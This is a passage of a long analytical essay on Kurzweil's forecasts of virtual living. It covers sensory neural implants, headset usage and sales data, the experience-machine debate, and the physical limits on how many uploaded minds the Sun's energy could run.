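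A computer could draw far fewer points if it showed fine detail only where the eye is looking. A common approximation is that visible detail halves 2.3 degrees from the centre of gaze, falls to a third at 4.6 degrees and keeps declining in the same way. On that assumption, the computer would have to draw fewer than a million separate points per eye, compared with about 160 million for a wide picture that is sharp everywhere. It would have to keep up with the eyes, which can jump to a new target in a few hundredths of a second, but people see poorly during the jump, which makes this easier.

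The same principle applies to objects. The program doesn't have to calculate the inside of a tree until somebody cuts it down, or the movements of people behind a closed door. If a user lights a candle and leaves for an hour, the program can work out how much wax is left when the user returns. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Nick Bostrom suggested that a simulation could fill in microscopic details only when someone looked through a microscope.

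A program that simulates a virtual world must store every detail somebody has already noticed, or the world will contradict itself. A record that a wall is blue takes almost no memory, but the records accumulate as people explore, and each new detail has to fit all the old ones. World models that lose details after a minute avoid having to store and match them all, but the worlds they generate don't stay consistent.

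### Writing sensations into the nervous system

The best evidence that electronics can replace a sense organ comes from cochlear implants, which more than a million people have received. A microphone picks up sound, a processor divides it into frequency bands, and between 12 and 22 electrodes in the inner ear stimulate different parts of the hearing nerve. Many users can hold a telephone conversation. Music is much harder, and melodies in particular often sound wrong.

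In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that a new generation of cochlear implants would offer "a thousand points of frequency resolution" and let deaf people hear music for the first time. The number of electrodes in the implants has hardly changed since. More electrodes would not help much by themselves, because current spreads through the fluid of the inner ear and neighbouring electrodes stimulate many of the same fibres. Lendra Friesen and colleagues found in 2001 that speech recognition stopped improving at roughly eight electrodes.

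PRIMA, a retinal implant made by Science Corporation, is the most successful recent device for sight. It is for people who have lost the light-sensitive cells in the centre of the retina but still have the nerve cells behind them. New Atlas' *Wireless retinal implant approved for sale across 30 countries* describes a chip two millimetres square with 378 pixels. A camera on the user's glasses films the scene, a projector sends it into the eye as near-infrared light, and each pixel turns the light into an electrical pulse that stimulates nearby cells. The light also powers the chip, so it needs no battery or cable.

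*Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz et al., 2025) reports a trial of the PRIMA implant in 38 patients. Of the 32 who completed the one-year assessment, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before. This is a major medical advance, but the picture is coarse, with about 3 pixels per degree of the visual field without magnification. Retinal Physician's *PRIMA Implant Shows Clinical Potential* puts the average final vision at around 20/400 and reports surgical complications in 19 patients.

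Brain implants could help people without working eyes or optic nerves. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues described a woman, blind for 16 years, who had 96 electrodes in her visual cortex for six months. She saw spots of light and could recognise some letters. Neuralink's Blindsight would send camera images to the same region. In early December 2026 Neuralink's owner, Elon Musk, said it would be available soon, but Realitatea's *Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare* (2026) notes that nobody has yet tested it in a person.

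Ta Nea's *Νέο «θαύμα» από τον Μασκ και την Neuralink* (2026) reports that a 2024 University of Washington study cast doubt on whether cortical implants could produce sharp vision, because an electrode is not equivalent to a camera pixel. One electrode activates many neurons, which normally respond to features such as edges at a particular angle, so the person sees a blurred shape instead of a neat dot. According to Finance.ua's *Neuralink готовит имплант Blindsight для восстановления зрения*, even about 45,000 electrodes would give only a blurred picture.

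Researchers have had somewhat more success with touch. In 2016 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh stimulated the touch area of a paralysed man's brain through 64 electrodes. He felt pressure and tingling in his own hand, and the location depended on which electrode was active. When the team later connected the electrodes to sensors on a robot hand, he moved objects about twice as fast. In 2025 Giacomo Valle and colleagues at the University of Chicago activated electrodes in patterns and sequences that made volunteers feel edges, curves and movement across the skin. These are virtual sensations, though they cover only parts of one hand.

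### Reading movements and blocking real ones

Reading intended movement is the most advanced of the abilities Kurzweil's second stage requires. Neuralink's Telepathy implant has 1,024 electrodes on fine threads in the part of the brain that controls movement. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* reports that 21 people with paralysis had joined its trials by January 2026, and that they use the implant to move a cursor, play games, write code and draw. Some threads slipped out of the first patient's brain, and engineers had to rewrite the software to restore his control. In November 2026 the company announced that US regulators had authorised a pivotal trial, the kind that normally comes before an application for approval.

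Other groups have read finer movements. In 2025 Matthew Willsey and colleagues let a paralysed man fly a virtual drone through an obstacle course by trying to move his fingers. The program used signals from 192 electrodes to track three groups of fingers, with two directions of movement for the thumb. A whole hand has more than 20 independent movements, and a body has far more. People who can move don't need surgery for this, because a wristband can detect the muscles' electrical activity and cameras can track the rest of the body.

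Researchers have given much less attention to blocking signals, because patients with implants rarely need it. A deaf person's ear sends few competing signals, and a paralysed person's limbs already stay still. A healthy user, however, would still feel the chair they were sitting in unless the system blocked those signals. Anaesthetics can block nerves, but they take effect and wear off slowly. Rapidly alternating currents can block a nerve and release it again within seconds, though they often set off a burst of nerve activity first. They also affect whole bundles of fibres, including ones the user may need, such as those that carry pain from a burn.

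### How many fibres would a device have to reach?

The table compares implants with the nerves whose signals they would have to replace.

| Sense | Nerve fibres | Implant | Electrodes or pixels | What users perceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | About 1 million per eye | PRIMA | 378 | Letters and words, coarsely |
| Hearing | About 30,000 per ear | Cochlear implant | 12–22 | Speech, but music poorly |
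| Touch | About 230,000 in the whole body | Electrodes in the brain | 64 | Pressure, edges and movement on parts of a hand |

PRIMA has one pixel for roughly every 2,600 fibres of the optic nerve, and Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes would provide one for roughly every thousand. These ratios exaggerate the difficulty in one way, because the brain can do a lot with an incomplete signal. People can understand speech with cochlear implants, for example. But understanding speech is much less demanding than hearing an orchestra, and Kurzweil forecast a virtual experience as rich as the real one.

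Sight has by far the most nerve fibres, but it needs an implant least because displays can send light straight to the retina. Engineers are already improving headsets, spatial sound, eye tracking and generated scenes. They are also improving movement tracking, at least for people who can move and wear sensors. Together, these technologies could probably produce a world that looks and sounds real without connecting anything to the nerves.

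A person lying still needs the second stage to feel the weight of a suitcase, the ground underfoot and the pull of a fast turn. Touch and balance together involve about 270,000 fibres, and pain, temperature and limb position would add many more. The 270,000 alone is about 260 times the number of electrodes in Neuralink's implant, or eight doublings. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, eight doublings would take nearly 60 years.

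Companies may move faster than that. Musk has promised an implant three times as capable as the present one, and about five such threefold increases would be enough. But each electrode would also have to stimulate its own fibre without activating neighbouring ones, which is probably harder than adding electrodes.

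## Would people spend most of their lives in virtual worlds?

Even with perfect equipment, Kurzweil's forecast would come true only if people chose to spend most of their time using it. How close they already are depends on what counts as virtual. Kurzweil counted the telephone, and by that standard video calls, group chats and online games count too. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, defines the "metaverse", the industry's name for a shared virtual world, just as broadly. In The Shortcut's *Meta says it isn't shutting down Horizon Worlds VR after all*, he says that someone at the dinner table who is looking at a phone and hears nothing has gone "through the glowing rectangle into a digital space".

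This definition covers almost anything absorbing, including a good novel. When Kurzweil claimed that the "bulk of our experiences" would become virtual, he was also predicting nanobots that would replace every sense. Testing his claim fairly requires a stricter definition, such as a computer-generated place that surrounds users and responds to what they do. Video games on an ordinary screen only partly meet this definition, because they respond to players but don't surround them.

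### Hours on screens and hours in headsets

On the broad definition, the forecast may be close to coming true in some countries. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) reports that adults in the UK spend an average of four and a half hours a day online. Ofcom's *Online Nations Report 2025* (2025) specifies that this covers personal phones, tablets and computers, but not work devices. Ofcom's *Tuning into YouTube* (2025) gives the same figure for television and video at home in 2024. Together the two figures come to nine hours, more than half of a 16-hour waking day. The actual total is lower, because a video on a phone can count in both and many people scroll while the television is on, but neither figure includes time at an office computer.

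American figures are lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) asked about 6,100 people what they had done the day before. In 2025 the average person watched television for 2.6 hours and spent 37 minutes playing games or using a computer for leisure, together about a fifth of the waking day. The survey records only the main activity at each moment, so it misses things like checking a phone while cooking. Worldwide, internet users spend about 4 hours 45 minutes a day on online media, according to DataReportal figures in Habertürk's *İnternette geçirilen süre şaşırttı*.

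People spend very little of this time in anything like a virtual world. PPC Land's *VAB finds video holds 51% of US leisure time* splits the 37 minutes for Americans into 24 for games, including board games, and 13 for other computer use.

Headset use is much lower still. In VRChat, one of the busiest virtual worlds, people meet in places that other users have built. Road to VR's *'VRChat' Reveals Key Stats, Claiming Significant Growth in Japanese Usership* reports a daily average of 100,000 people online at once and a record of 158,192, set during a virtual concert. Well over half of the users wear a headset, according to UploadVR's *VRChat Set A New Concurrent User Record On New Year's Eve* (2026). If 100,000 people are online around the clock, they spend a total of 2.4 million hours a day in VRChat, or about one second for each person on Earth.

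VRChat is only one app, but allowing generously for the others doesn't change much. If 50 million people wore a headset for an hour every day, the worldwide average would still be only 22 seconds a day per person. Fifty million is about eight times the number of headsets and display glasses that the research firm Omdia expected manufacturers to ship in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta and Google push industry towards XR glasses* (2026).

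| What counts as virtual | Average time per person per day |
|---|---|
| Anything on a screen | 4.5 to 9 hours for UK adults, not counting work |
| Games | 24 minutes in the US, board games included |
| A world that surrounds the user | 22 seconds worldwide, on a generous assumption |

### Falling sales and Meta's retreat

The headset market is shrinking. Cyprus Mail's *Consumers swap bulky VR headsets for lightweight XR glasses* (2026) reports Omdia's count of 1.9 million headsets and display glasses shipped in the first half of 2026, down 38.7 percent from a year earlier. Glasses rose from 10.2 to 25.8 percent of shipments, so headset shipments fell by about half, from roughly 2.8 million to 1.4 million. Most of these glasses show a phone's or computer's picture in front of the wearer's eyes without shutting out the room. An Omdia analyst says that buyers are willing to "trade some immersion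 for less friction", whereas the forecast depends on people choosing more immersion.

Other firms report smaller declines because they group products differently. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) reports that headset shipments fell 18 percent in the second quarter. IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) reports a fall in the same quarter of 22.3 percent for mixed-reality headsets, which can also show the wearer's real surroundings, and 37.6 percent for purely virtual ones.

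Some of the decline is unrelated to what people want from virtual worlds. Meta raised the price of its Quest headsets in April 2026 because memory chips had become more expensive, and it had no new model to sell. But according to Omdia, the market had already shrunk four years in a row since its pandemic peak. Quest shipments fell 42.3 percent in 2025, before the price rise, according to IDC figures in IT-Online's *Smart glasses redefine XR market* (2026).

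Sales can also fall while use holds up, since old headsets still work. In *Our Renewed Focus in 2026*, a statement to developers from Meta, Ryan (2026) concedes that virtual reality has grown less than the company hoped, but says that customers spent about as much on the Quest platform in 2025 as the year before. Meta is still funding Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets and smart glasses, which it expects to lose 18 to 19 billion dollars in 2026 (Meta, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, now plans to release new virtual reality devices only for "major breakthroughs", according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026).

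Meta's virtual worlds did worse than its headsets. Zuckerberg said in 2021 that the metaverse could reach a billion people. Horizon Worlds, the company's main attempt, reportedly drew a few hundred thousand a month, according to Outlook Business' *Why Is Meta Shutting 'Horizon Worlds VR'*. In February 2026 Meta closed its virtual office, Horizon Workrooms, as ITC.ua's *Meta отключает Horizon Worlds на VR-гарнитурах Quest* (2026) reports. In March it announced that it would remove Horizon Worlds from headsets, then decided within days to keep the existing worlds open to people who already used them. Most of the worlds are moving to Horizon Create, a phone app for making and playing mobile games, according to Luna's *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* (2026).

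The phone version of Horizon Worlds had more than quadrupled its monthly users in 2025, so Meta followed its audience to the less immersive product. The comparison isn't quite fair to headsets, because nearly everyone already owns a phone and Meta can advertise a free game to billions of people. Still, UploadVR's *As Horizon & Rec Room Fold, VRChat Is Hitting Usage Records* notes that Quest owners, who already had headsets, tended to resent having it pushed on them.

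Rec Room, an older rival, announced that it would close on 1 June 2026. Geo News' *Rec Room to shut down exactly on its 10th anniversary* (2026) reports that its 150 million users had played for a combined 68,000 years, which is an average of about four hours per user over a decade. VRChat, meanwhile, keeps setting records. So a small group of people like virtual worlds enough to return night after night, while a much larger group have tried one and left.

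### Why the forecasters expected people to move

Kurzweil told an audience of graphics programmers that they could build a more interesting world than the natural one. He said people would visit it with one close friend or a few thousand, and could have a different body for each occasion. They could also record everything they sensed and felt, and let others replay it. A man could learn something of what it is like to be a woman, or a giant squid. Moravec expected artificial bodies to be stronger and faster than the originals, with better senses. An ageing person could compensate for failing senses with "some kind of 'volume control'".

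Cost and safety are further reasons to spend more of life in virtual worlds. A real beach has room for only so many people, but copying a virtual one costs almost nothing, and falling off a virtual cliff causes no injury. People who are bedridden or live far from their friends have the most to gain. Everyone would still need food and housing, so a virtual life saves money on travel and luxuries but not on rent.

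Moravec's comparison with indoor life is probably the best of these arguments, because it describes a change of the same size that has already happened. Neil Klepeis and colleagues (2001) surveyed more than 9,000 Americans and found that they spent 87 percent of their time in buildings and another 6 percent in vehicles. People moved inside for heating, kitchens and eventually jobs, without having to be persuaded that the indoors was better than the outdoors. If employers and schools moved into virtual worlds first, most of life could likewise become virtual without anyone preferring it overall.

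One weakness of the comparison is that a house meets a bodily need for shelter, while a headset meets no bodily need and at present makes people less comfortable. In 2022 Verena Biener and colleagues had 16 people work in virtual reality for eight hours a day for a week, at a virtual desk that imitated an ordinary one. The participants rated it worse than a real desk on most measures, though they got somewhat used to it. Two other people dropped out on the first day with migraine, nausea or anxiety. The experiment was more a test of a bad headset than of a good virtual world, but jobs will not move into virtual reality until it is comfortable to work there.

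### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether anyone should want to use such equipment for life if it worked perfectly. In his thought experiment, neuroscientists can give a person floating in a tank the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend by stimulating their brain. Customers choose two years of experiences from a catalogue, then come out briefly to choose the next two years. While they are inside, they don't know that none of it is happening.

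Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into an experience machine, for three reasons. People want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, but someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. And the machine would confine them to a world made by people, with no contact with any deeper reality. If he is right, more matters than how a life feels from the inside.

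His prediction holds up when people consider his own version of the story. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which had 1,785 respondents, David Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers whether they would enter the machine. Thirteen percent said yes or leaned that way, and 77 percent said no. Dan Weijers (2014) asked students a similar question, and 84 percent declined.

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were refusing because they prefer the life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he reversed the story by asking students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had come from an experience machine. They could stay connected or leave. He told one group nothing about their life outside, and 46 percent chose to stay. He told another group that outside they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and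 87 percent chose to stay. He told a third group that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and half still chose to stay.

If people cared about reality above all, nearly all of them would have left, at least for Monaco. The groups had only about 24 students each, too few for the difference between 46 and 50 percent to be meaningful, but both figures are far above the 13 percent of philosophers who would enter. Bias could explain the choice to stay, but students may also be thinking of friends and family, who are part of the life they know, and loyalty to them is not obviously a mistake.

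Weijers tried to remove the bias and the attachments. He asked participants to advise a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, without noticing the switches. The stranger now had to settle in one or the other, and participants split almost evenly over which he should choose.

People also dislike the machinery. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29 percent of their participants would connect to an experience machine, but 53 percent would take a pill that affected their experiences similarly. When the pill improved how well they functioned in the real world, 89 percent would take it. People do seem to value contact with reality, but much less consistently than Nozick's story suggests, and the number who would give it up depends heavily on how the experimenter describes the choice.

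None of these experiments measures quite what Kurzweil forecast, because their participants made a single choice for life, whereas a headset user decides again every evening. Someone who would never get into the tank might still spend nine hours a day in virtual places without feeling inconsistent.

### Are virtual things real?

A shared virtual world also lacks the features of Nozick's machine that many people find most objectionable. Users know where they are, and nobody has scripted what they will do. The other people are real, so a quarrel in a virtual café is as real as one over the telephone. Someone can be brave or kind in a virtual world if other people have something at stake there, so much of what Nozick said about doing things and being a certain kind of person doesn't apply. But in a 2000 article, Nozick maintained that a virtual reality's contents would not become truly real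 even if everybody were plugged into it.

Chalmers disagrees. In *Reality+* (2022), he argues that virtual objects are digital objects, made of data in a computer. A virtual sword exists because its data exist, and it affects other data and players. It doesn't disappear when people stop thinking about it, and it doesn't deceive experienced users, who know it is virtual. He concludes that a life among such things can be as meaningful as a physical one, and that in the long run it will often be a reasonable choice.

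In *Virtual Reality: Digital or Fictional?* (2019), Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman replied to an earlier version of this argument. They think virtual objects are fictions, and the data and pictures are props, like a stick that a child uses as a sword. On their view, players who slay a dragon really use a controller, but they slay the dragon only in the fiction.

Both descriptions can be partly right, depending on the object. Chalmers grants that a virtual cat is not a real cat. But conversations, promises, chess matches and songs survive the move to a virtual world more or less intact, while eating a meal, giving birth and planting a tree do not. How much a virtual life is worth therefore depends mostly on how much of a good life consists of the things that survive, and people will differ about that. A gardener, for example, would lose far more than a mathematician with friends abroad.

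Even someone who accepts all of Chalmers's argument has reason to worry about who runs a virtual world. Rec Room's users had made friends and built places there, and the company gave them two months' notice. Chalmers worries about virtual worlds that corporations own and govern. People in physical places also depend on landlords, governments and power companies, but the failure of one company can erase an entire virtual world, including its users' virtual bodies. Users could reduce the risk by keeping their own copies of what they build, or by insisting on common standards that let them move it elsewhere. The largest virtual worlds have mostly not allowed this so far, since companies have little reason to make leaving easy.

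Nozick's objection to human-made reality also still applies, and it is partly about the loss of nature. Some evidence suggests that pictures of nature are a poor substitute. Peter Kahn and colleagues (2008) gave 90 people mildly stressful tasks in an office with a window onto greenery, a large screen showing the same view, or a blank wall. Heart rates recovered faster with the window than with the wall, but the screen did no better than the wall.

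A headset may do somewhat better than a screen. Matthew Browning and colleagues (2020) compared six minutes outdoors with six minutes of 360-degree video from the same spot. Both were more restorative than sitting in a room without nature, but only the real outdoors improved people's mood. Better displays could narrow the gap, though they can't satisfy people who care that the forest is wild rather than designed. City dwellers already live with very little wild nature, and most don't think this makes their lives worthless.

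The danger and difficulty of physical places can also be part of their appeal. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil describes a virtual Mount Everest and wonders whether people will still bother with the real one. The science writer Sam Kean replies in *We Are the Borg*, in The American Scholar, that the danger "was always at least half the attraction", and that the rest was the challenge of enduring pain to do something that seemed impossible. He is surely right about climbers, but only a few thousand people have ever reached the summit, and most people live without that challenge. Kurzweil's forecast requires only that most hours become virtual, so it could still come true if people spent the rest climbing, gardening and hugging their children.

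### What would show that preferences are moving?

The number of hours owners still use their headsets a year after buying them would be a better measure than headset sales, because many buyers stop using them. If that number rose from one year to the next, particularly among people who don't play many games, it would be good evidence for Kurzweil's forecast.

Evidence that people prefer virtual experience should also come from people who have a real alternative. Headset shipments peaked when the pandemic kept people at home and fell when they could go out again, which suggests that many buyers wanted a temporary substitute for going out rather than a permanent replacement. It would be more convincing if people who could have the real holiday, concert or office chose the virtual version. Employers could provide some of this evidence by offering staff a choice between a good virtual office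 and a desk in town.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that Americans' daily leisure time with games and computers rose from 25 minutes in 2015 to 37 in 2025, while time spent mainly on socialising fell from 41 to 35. If time with games and computers kept rising by 12 minutes a decade, it would take almost 370 years to fill half the waking day, but if it kept growing by the same percentage, it would get there around 2090, just within Kurzweil's century. Two measurements are too few to show which curve is right, and most of this time is not spent in virtual worlds. The averages also don't show whether the people who play more are the ones who socialise less.

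Teenagers may provide an earlier sign. Americans aged 15 to 19 spend an hour and a half a day on games and leisure computing, more than any other age group. If they keep the habit in their late thirties, when people have the least free time, it probably reflects a generational change rather than a stage of life.

### People with no physical home

All of this assumes a living person who takes the headset off to eat. An uploaded person would have no biological body to go back to. They would wake up in a simulated body in a simulated room, and would have to hire a robot to visit the physical world. Moravec made a similar point about a brain kept alive without its body, which would have no "home" experiences to return to, though he thought its remote and virtual life would be "better than ever".

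People would then have to travel to the physical world, and the trip would be expensive because a robot body needs materials, repairs and physical space, while a simulated body needs only a little extra computing. Status quo bias would also favour virtual life, since it would be the life people already had, as in the scenario De Brigard gave his students. Most uploaded people would therefore probably spend most of their time in virtual places, even if they mildly preferred physical ones. Kean's climber could still climb Everest in a robot body, but would no longer risk dying there if a copy was running safely at home.

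Uploaded people would depend much more on whoever runs the computer than users of today's virtual worlds do. When Rec Room closed, its users lost a place to meet. A company that hosts uploaded people would also be running their minds, and could pause, alter or delete those minds as well as the place. Uploaded people might therefore have good reason to want their own robot body with the computer inside it, even if they rarely used the body to go anywhere.

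## How large could a society of software minds grow, and how would it live?

Anyone who hosts uploaded people needs computers to run them on, so the population depends on how much matter and energy the computers can use. In his 1992 essay, Moravec worked out how many people the solar system could store if engineers turned its matter into memory. He allowed 10¹⁵ bits for a human mind and 10¹⁸ bits for a person with a simulated body and immediate surroundings. A city of a million people would therefore take 10²⁴ bits. He put the number of atoms in the solar system at about 10⁵⁶ and assumed that 100 atoms could store one bit:

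10⁵⁶ atoms ÷ 100 atoms per bit ÷ 10²⁴ bits per city = 10³⁰ cities

That is enough for 10³⁶ people. AIs would need less room, because they could do without the simulated bodies that Moravec thought uploaded people would need to stay sane.

His estimate of storage density is cautious. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, sees no physical reason a single atom could not store a bit, and small quantum computers already do this. Even at 100 atoms per bit, a city of a million people would weigh only about two kilograms if it were made of carbon.

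Nearly all of the solar system's atoms are in the Sun, but a society that turned the Sun into memory would have no sunlight. The planets contain about 10⁵⁴ atoms, enough for 10²⁸ cities or 10³⁴ people. Most of those atoms are hydrogen in Jupiter, and hydrogen is a poor building material. The four rocky planets alone would hold about 3×10²⁴ cities.

The calculation also covers only storage. To be active, a stored mind has to run on a computer, which uses energy, gives off heat, makes errors and has to send signals between its parts. If each person in the two-kilogram city used 4 watts, a figure explained below, the city would produce 4 megawatts of heat. A room-temperature radiator in space would have to be larger than a football pitch to get rid of that heat.

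### The physical limits

The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits how much information fits in a region of space:

bits ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

Here R is the radius of the region, E is the total energy inside it (including the energy equivalent of its mass), c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. For a hydrogen atom, the formula gives about 2 million bits. Moravec puts this limit at about a megabyte, but his own estimate uses only a hundredth of a bit per atom. Storage is therefore very unlikely to limit such a society's growth.

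Energy also limits speed. A physical system needs a minimum time to change from one distinguishable state to another, and the more energy it has, the shorter that time is. Lloyd uses this to derive a maximum speed:

operations per second ≤ 2E / (πħ)

One kilogram of matter could perform at most 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations per second. To reach that speed, it would have to turn all its mass into energy, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. He calculates that such a computer, packed into one litre, would need about 4×10²⁶ watts to remove its errors, slightly more than the Sun's output, even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

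Long before a computer reached either of these limits, it would have a problem with heat. By Landauer's principle, which Carlsmith used to cap his estimates for the brain, erasing a bit at temperature T releases at least this much:

energy ≥ kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. The minimum exists because the laws of physics don't destroy information. When a computer resets a bit, the record of whether it was a 0 or a 1 has to go somewhere else, usually into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

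### How many minds could the Sun power?

The Sun gives off 3.8×10²⁶ watts. Dividing this by Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit at 300 K gives about 1.3×10⁴⁷ erasures per second. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) reaches the same order of magnitude for a structure at 290 K that uses 90 percent of the Sun's output.

The detailed emulation model described earlier takes 1.4×10¹⁹ operations per second. If each operation erases 100 bits, then:

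1.3×10⁴⁷ ÷ (1.4×10¹⁹ × 100) ≈ 10²⁶ minds

That's more than 10 million billion minds for every person alive in 2026. Each would use 4 watts and a human brain uses 20, so even a computer at Landauer's limit would be only five times as efficient as a brain when running this model.

The figure of 100 erasures is a guess. Scharf and Witkowski suggest about 1,000, because multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes roughly 32 × 32 steps. Existing chips are much further from Landauer's limit. An Nvidia H100 uses enough energy in one operation for about 240 million erasures at that limit.

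| Assumptions | Power per mind | Minds the Sun could run |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed emulation on chips as efficient as an H100 | 10 megawatts | 4×10¹⁹ |
| Detailed emulation, 1,000 erasures per operation | 40 watts | 10²⁵ |
| Detailed emulation, 100 erasures per operation | 4 watts | 10²⁶ |
| Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second, 100 erasures each | 30 millionths of a watt | 10³¹ |

Even the top row allows billions of times the present human population, so a very large society would not need perfect computers, but it would need most of a star's light. Companies have only just started on collecting it. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, reports that SpaceX unveiled a computing satellite in June 2026 that would supply about 120 kilowatts to its chips, and that it plans up to a million of them. A million would use about one part in 3×10¹⁵ of the Sun's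 output. With chips like the H100, that power could run roughly 12,000 detailed emulations.

Power is much scarcer than storage. The planets could store 10³⁴ people, but in the 100-erasure case sunlight can power only 10²⁶ of them at once, or one in 100 million. If everyone took turns, each person would get one second of life about every three years.

The waste heat needs somewhere to go, too. A structure that surrounds a star to collect its light is called a Dyson sphere, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, though it would be a swarm of satellites because a solid shell would be unstable. It must radiate away as much energy as it absorbs, which fixes its size:

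L = 4πR²σT⁴

L is the star's output, R is the radius of the sphere, T is the temperature of its outer surface and σ is a constant. At 300 K, the sphere around the Sun would have a radius of about 1.7 times the Earth–Sun distance.

A colder sphere can do more with the same light because each erasure costs less. The astronomer Jason Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, gives the maximum number of erasures per second as:

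(4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

Here T* is the temperature of the star's surface. The factor of 4/3 appears because radiation carries away more entropy per unit of energy than heat flowing into a large body at the same temperature. For the Sun and a 300 K sphere, the formula gives 1.7×10⁴⁷, close to the result of the simpler calculation.

But halving a sphere's temperature, which roughly doubles the number of erasures, also quadruples its radius and multiplies its area by 16. At 3 K, the society would have about a hundred times as many minds, spread over 100 million times the area, with its edge a quarter of a light year from the Sun. Wright concludes that a society short of building material should generally make its spheres small and hot.

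Some writers have proposed a "Matrioshka brain", nested spheres that each run on the waste heat of the one inside. Wright finds little or no advantage in the extra layers, because an ideal outer sphere can already use the full temperature difference between the starlight and its own surface.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, and a computer doesn't have to erase bits to calculate. Lloyd gives the example of the NOT operation, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Anyone who knows the output can work out the input, so no information is lost. AND does lose information, because its output is 0 for three different pairs of inputs.

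In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps. It saves all its intermediate results, copies the answer and then runs the calculation backwards to restore its memory to its original state. This takes extra time and memory, but in principle it avoids the energy needed to erase the intermediate results. The estimate of 10²⁶ people assumes a computer that isn't reversible. If a reversible emulation erased only one bit for every 10,000 operations, the Sun could run about 10³² people.

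A reversible computer would still have to erase some information. Stray heat flips bits, and a computer that corrects the error must eventually erase the record of it. Wright therefore thinks that such a computer would still be limited by how fast it could get rid of disorder. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković add that creating blank memory also takes energy. A person who keeps learning needs a steady supply of blank memory or has to forget things.

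Reversible computers also suffer from a kind of friction. According to Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, the most physically realistic designs produce less disorder per operation when they run more slowly. Errors, however, accumulate with time. If τ is the time one operation takes, and a and b measure friction and errors, the trade-off is:

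cost per operation = a/τ + bτ

Each design has a most economical speed, where τ = √(a/b). Above that speed, friction soon accounts for most of the cost. In that range, a mind that runs ten times slower uses a tenth of the energy per thought and has a tenth as many thoughts per second, so it needs only a hundredth of the power. A hundred slow minds could therefore run on the power of one fast mind and together do ten times as much thinking. Since the solar system has far more room for memory than power to run it, a society that wanted as much thought as possible would probably consist of a vast number of slow minds.

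### Distance for fast minds

Some people would still want to run fast, for example to finish an invention before their competitors. Messages would then seem slower to them. A light signal takes 0.067 seconds to go halfway round the Earth, which would feel like about 18 hours to a mind running a million times faster than ours. A reply from the other side of the planet would seem to take a day and a half. Moravec noticed that as minds speed up, fixed places seem to move apart, so the inhabitants would feel that their world was expanding.

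| Distance | Time for a light signal | How long it seems to a mind a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | 0.1 microseconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Halfway round the Earth | 0.067 seconds | 18 hours |
| Earth to Moon | 1.3 seconds | 15 days |
| Across a 300 K sphere around the Sun | 29 minutes | 54 years |
| Nearest star after the Sun | 4.2 years | 4.2 million years |

A fast mind would have to be compact. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, an essay on planet-sized computers, gives signal delays of a few milliseconds to 100 milliseconds inside a human brain. For delays to stay in proportion to its speed of thought, a mind a million times faster would have to fit within about 30 metres. A signal needs up to half a second to cross a computer as large as Jupiter, which such a mind would experience as more than five days. A computer of that size could hold a society of fast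 minds or one slow mind, but not one fast mind that used all of it.

The wiring between processors would take up much of the space in a very large computer. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) describes one design, a sphere of diamond-like material about 9,000 kilometres in size, in which wiring fills more than 99.9 percent of the volume.

Heat makes it hard for fast minds to live close together. An emulation that uses 4 watts at human speed would use 4 megawatts at a million times that speed. A ball 30 metres across at 300 K radiates only about 1.3 megawatts, too little to cool even one such mind. Pumped water would help, but if it warmed by 20 degrees, a city of a million such minds would need about 50,000 cubic metres per second, around a quarter of the Amazon's flow. Reversible computers would produce less heat, though the heat from each operation rises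 with speed.

The inhabitants would therefore have to choose between thinking fast and belonging to a large society. At human speed, people anywhere on the sphere around the Sun could exchange messages within an hour and might share a government. If they thought a million times as fast, news of a vote on the far side would seem to take a human lifetime to arrive, and each neighbourhood would need its own laws.

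### Insiders and outsiders

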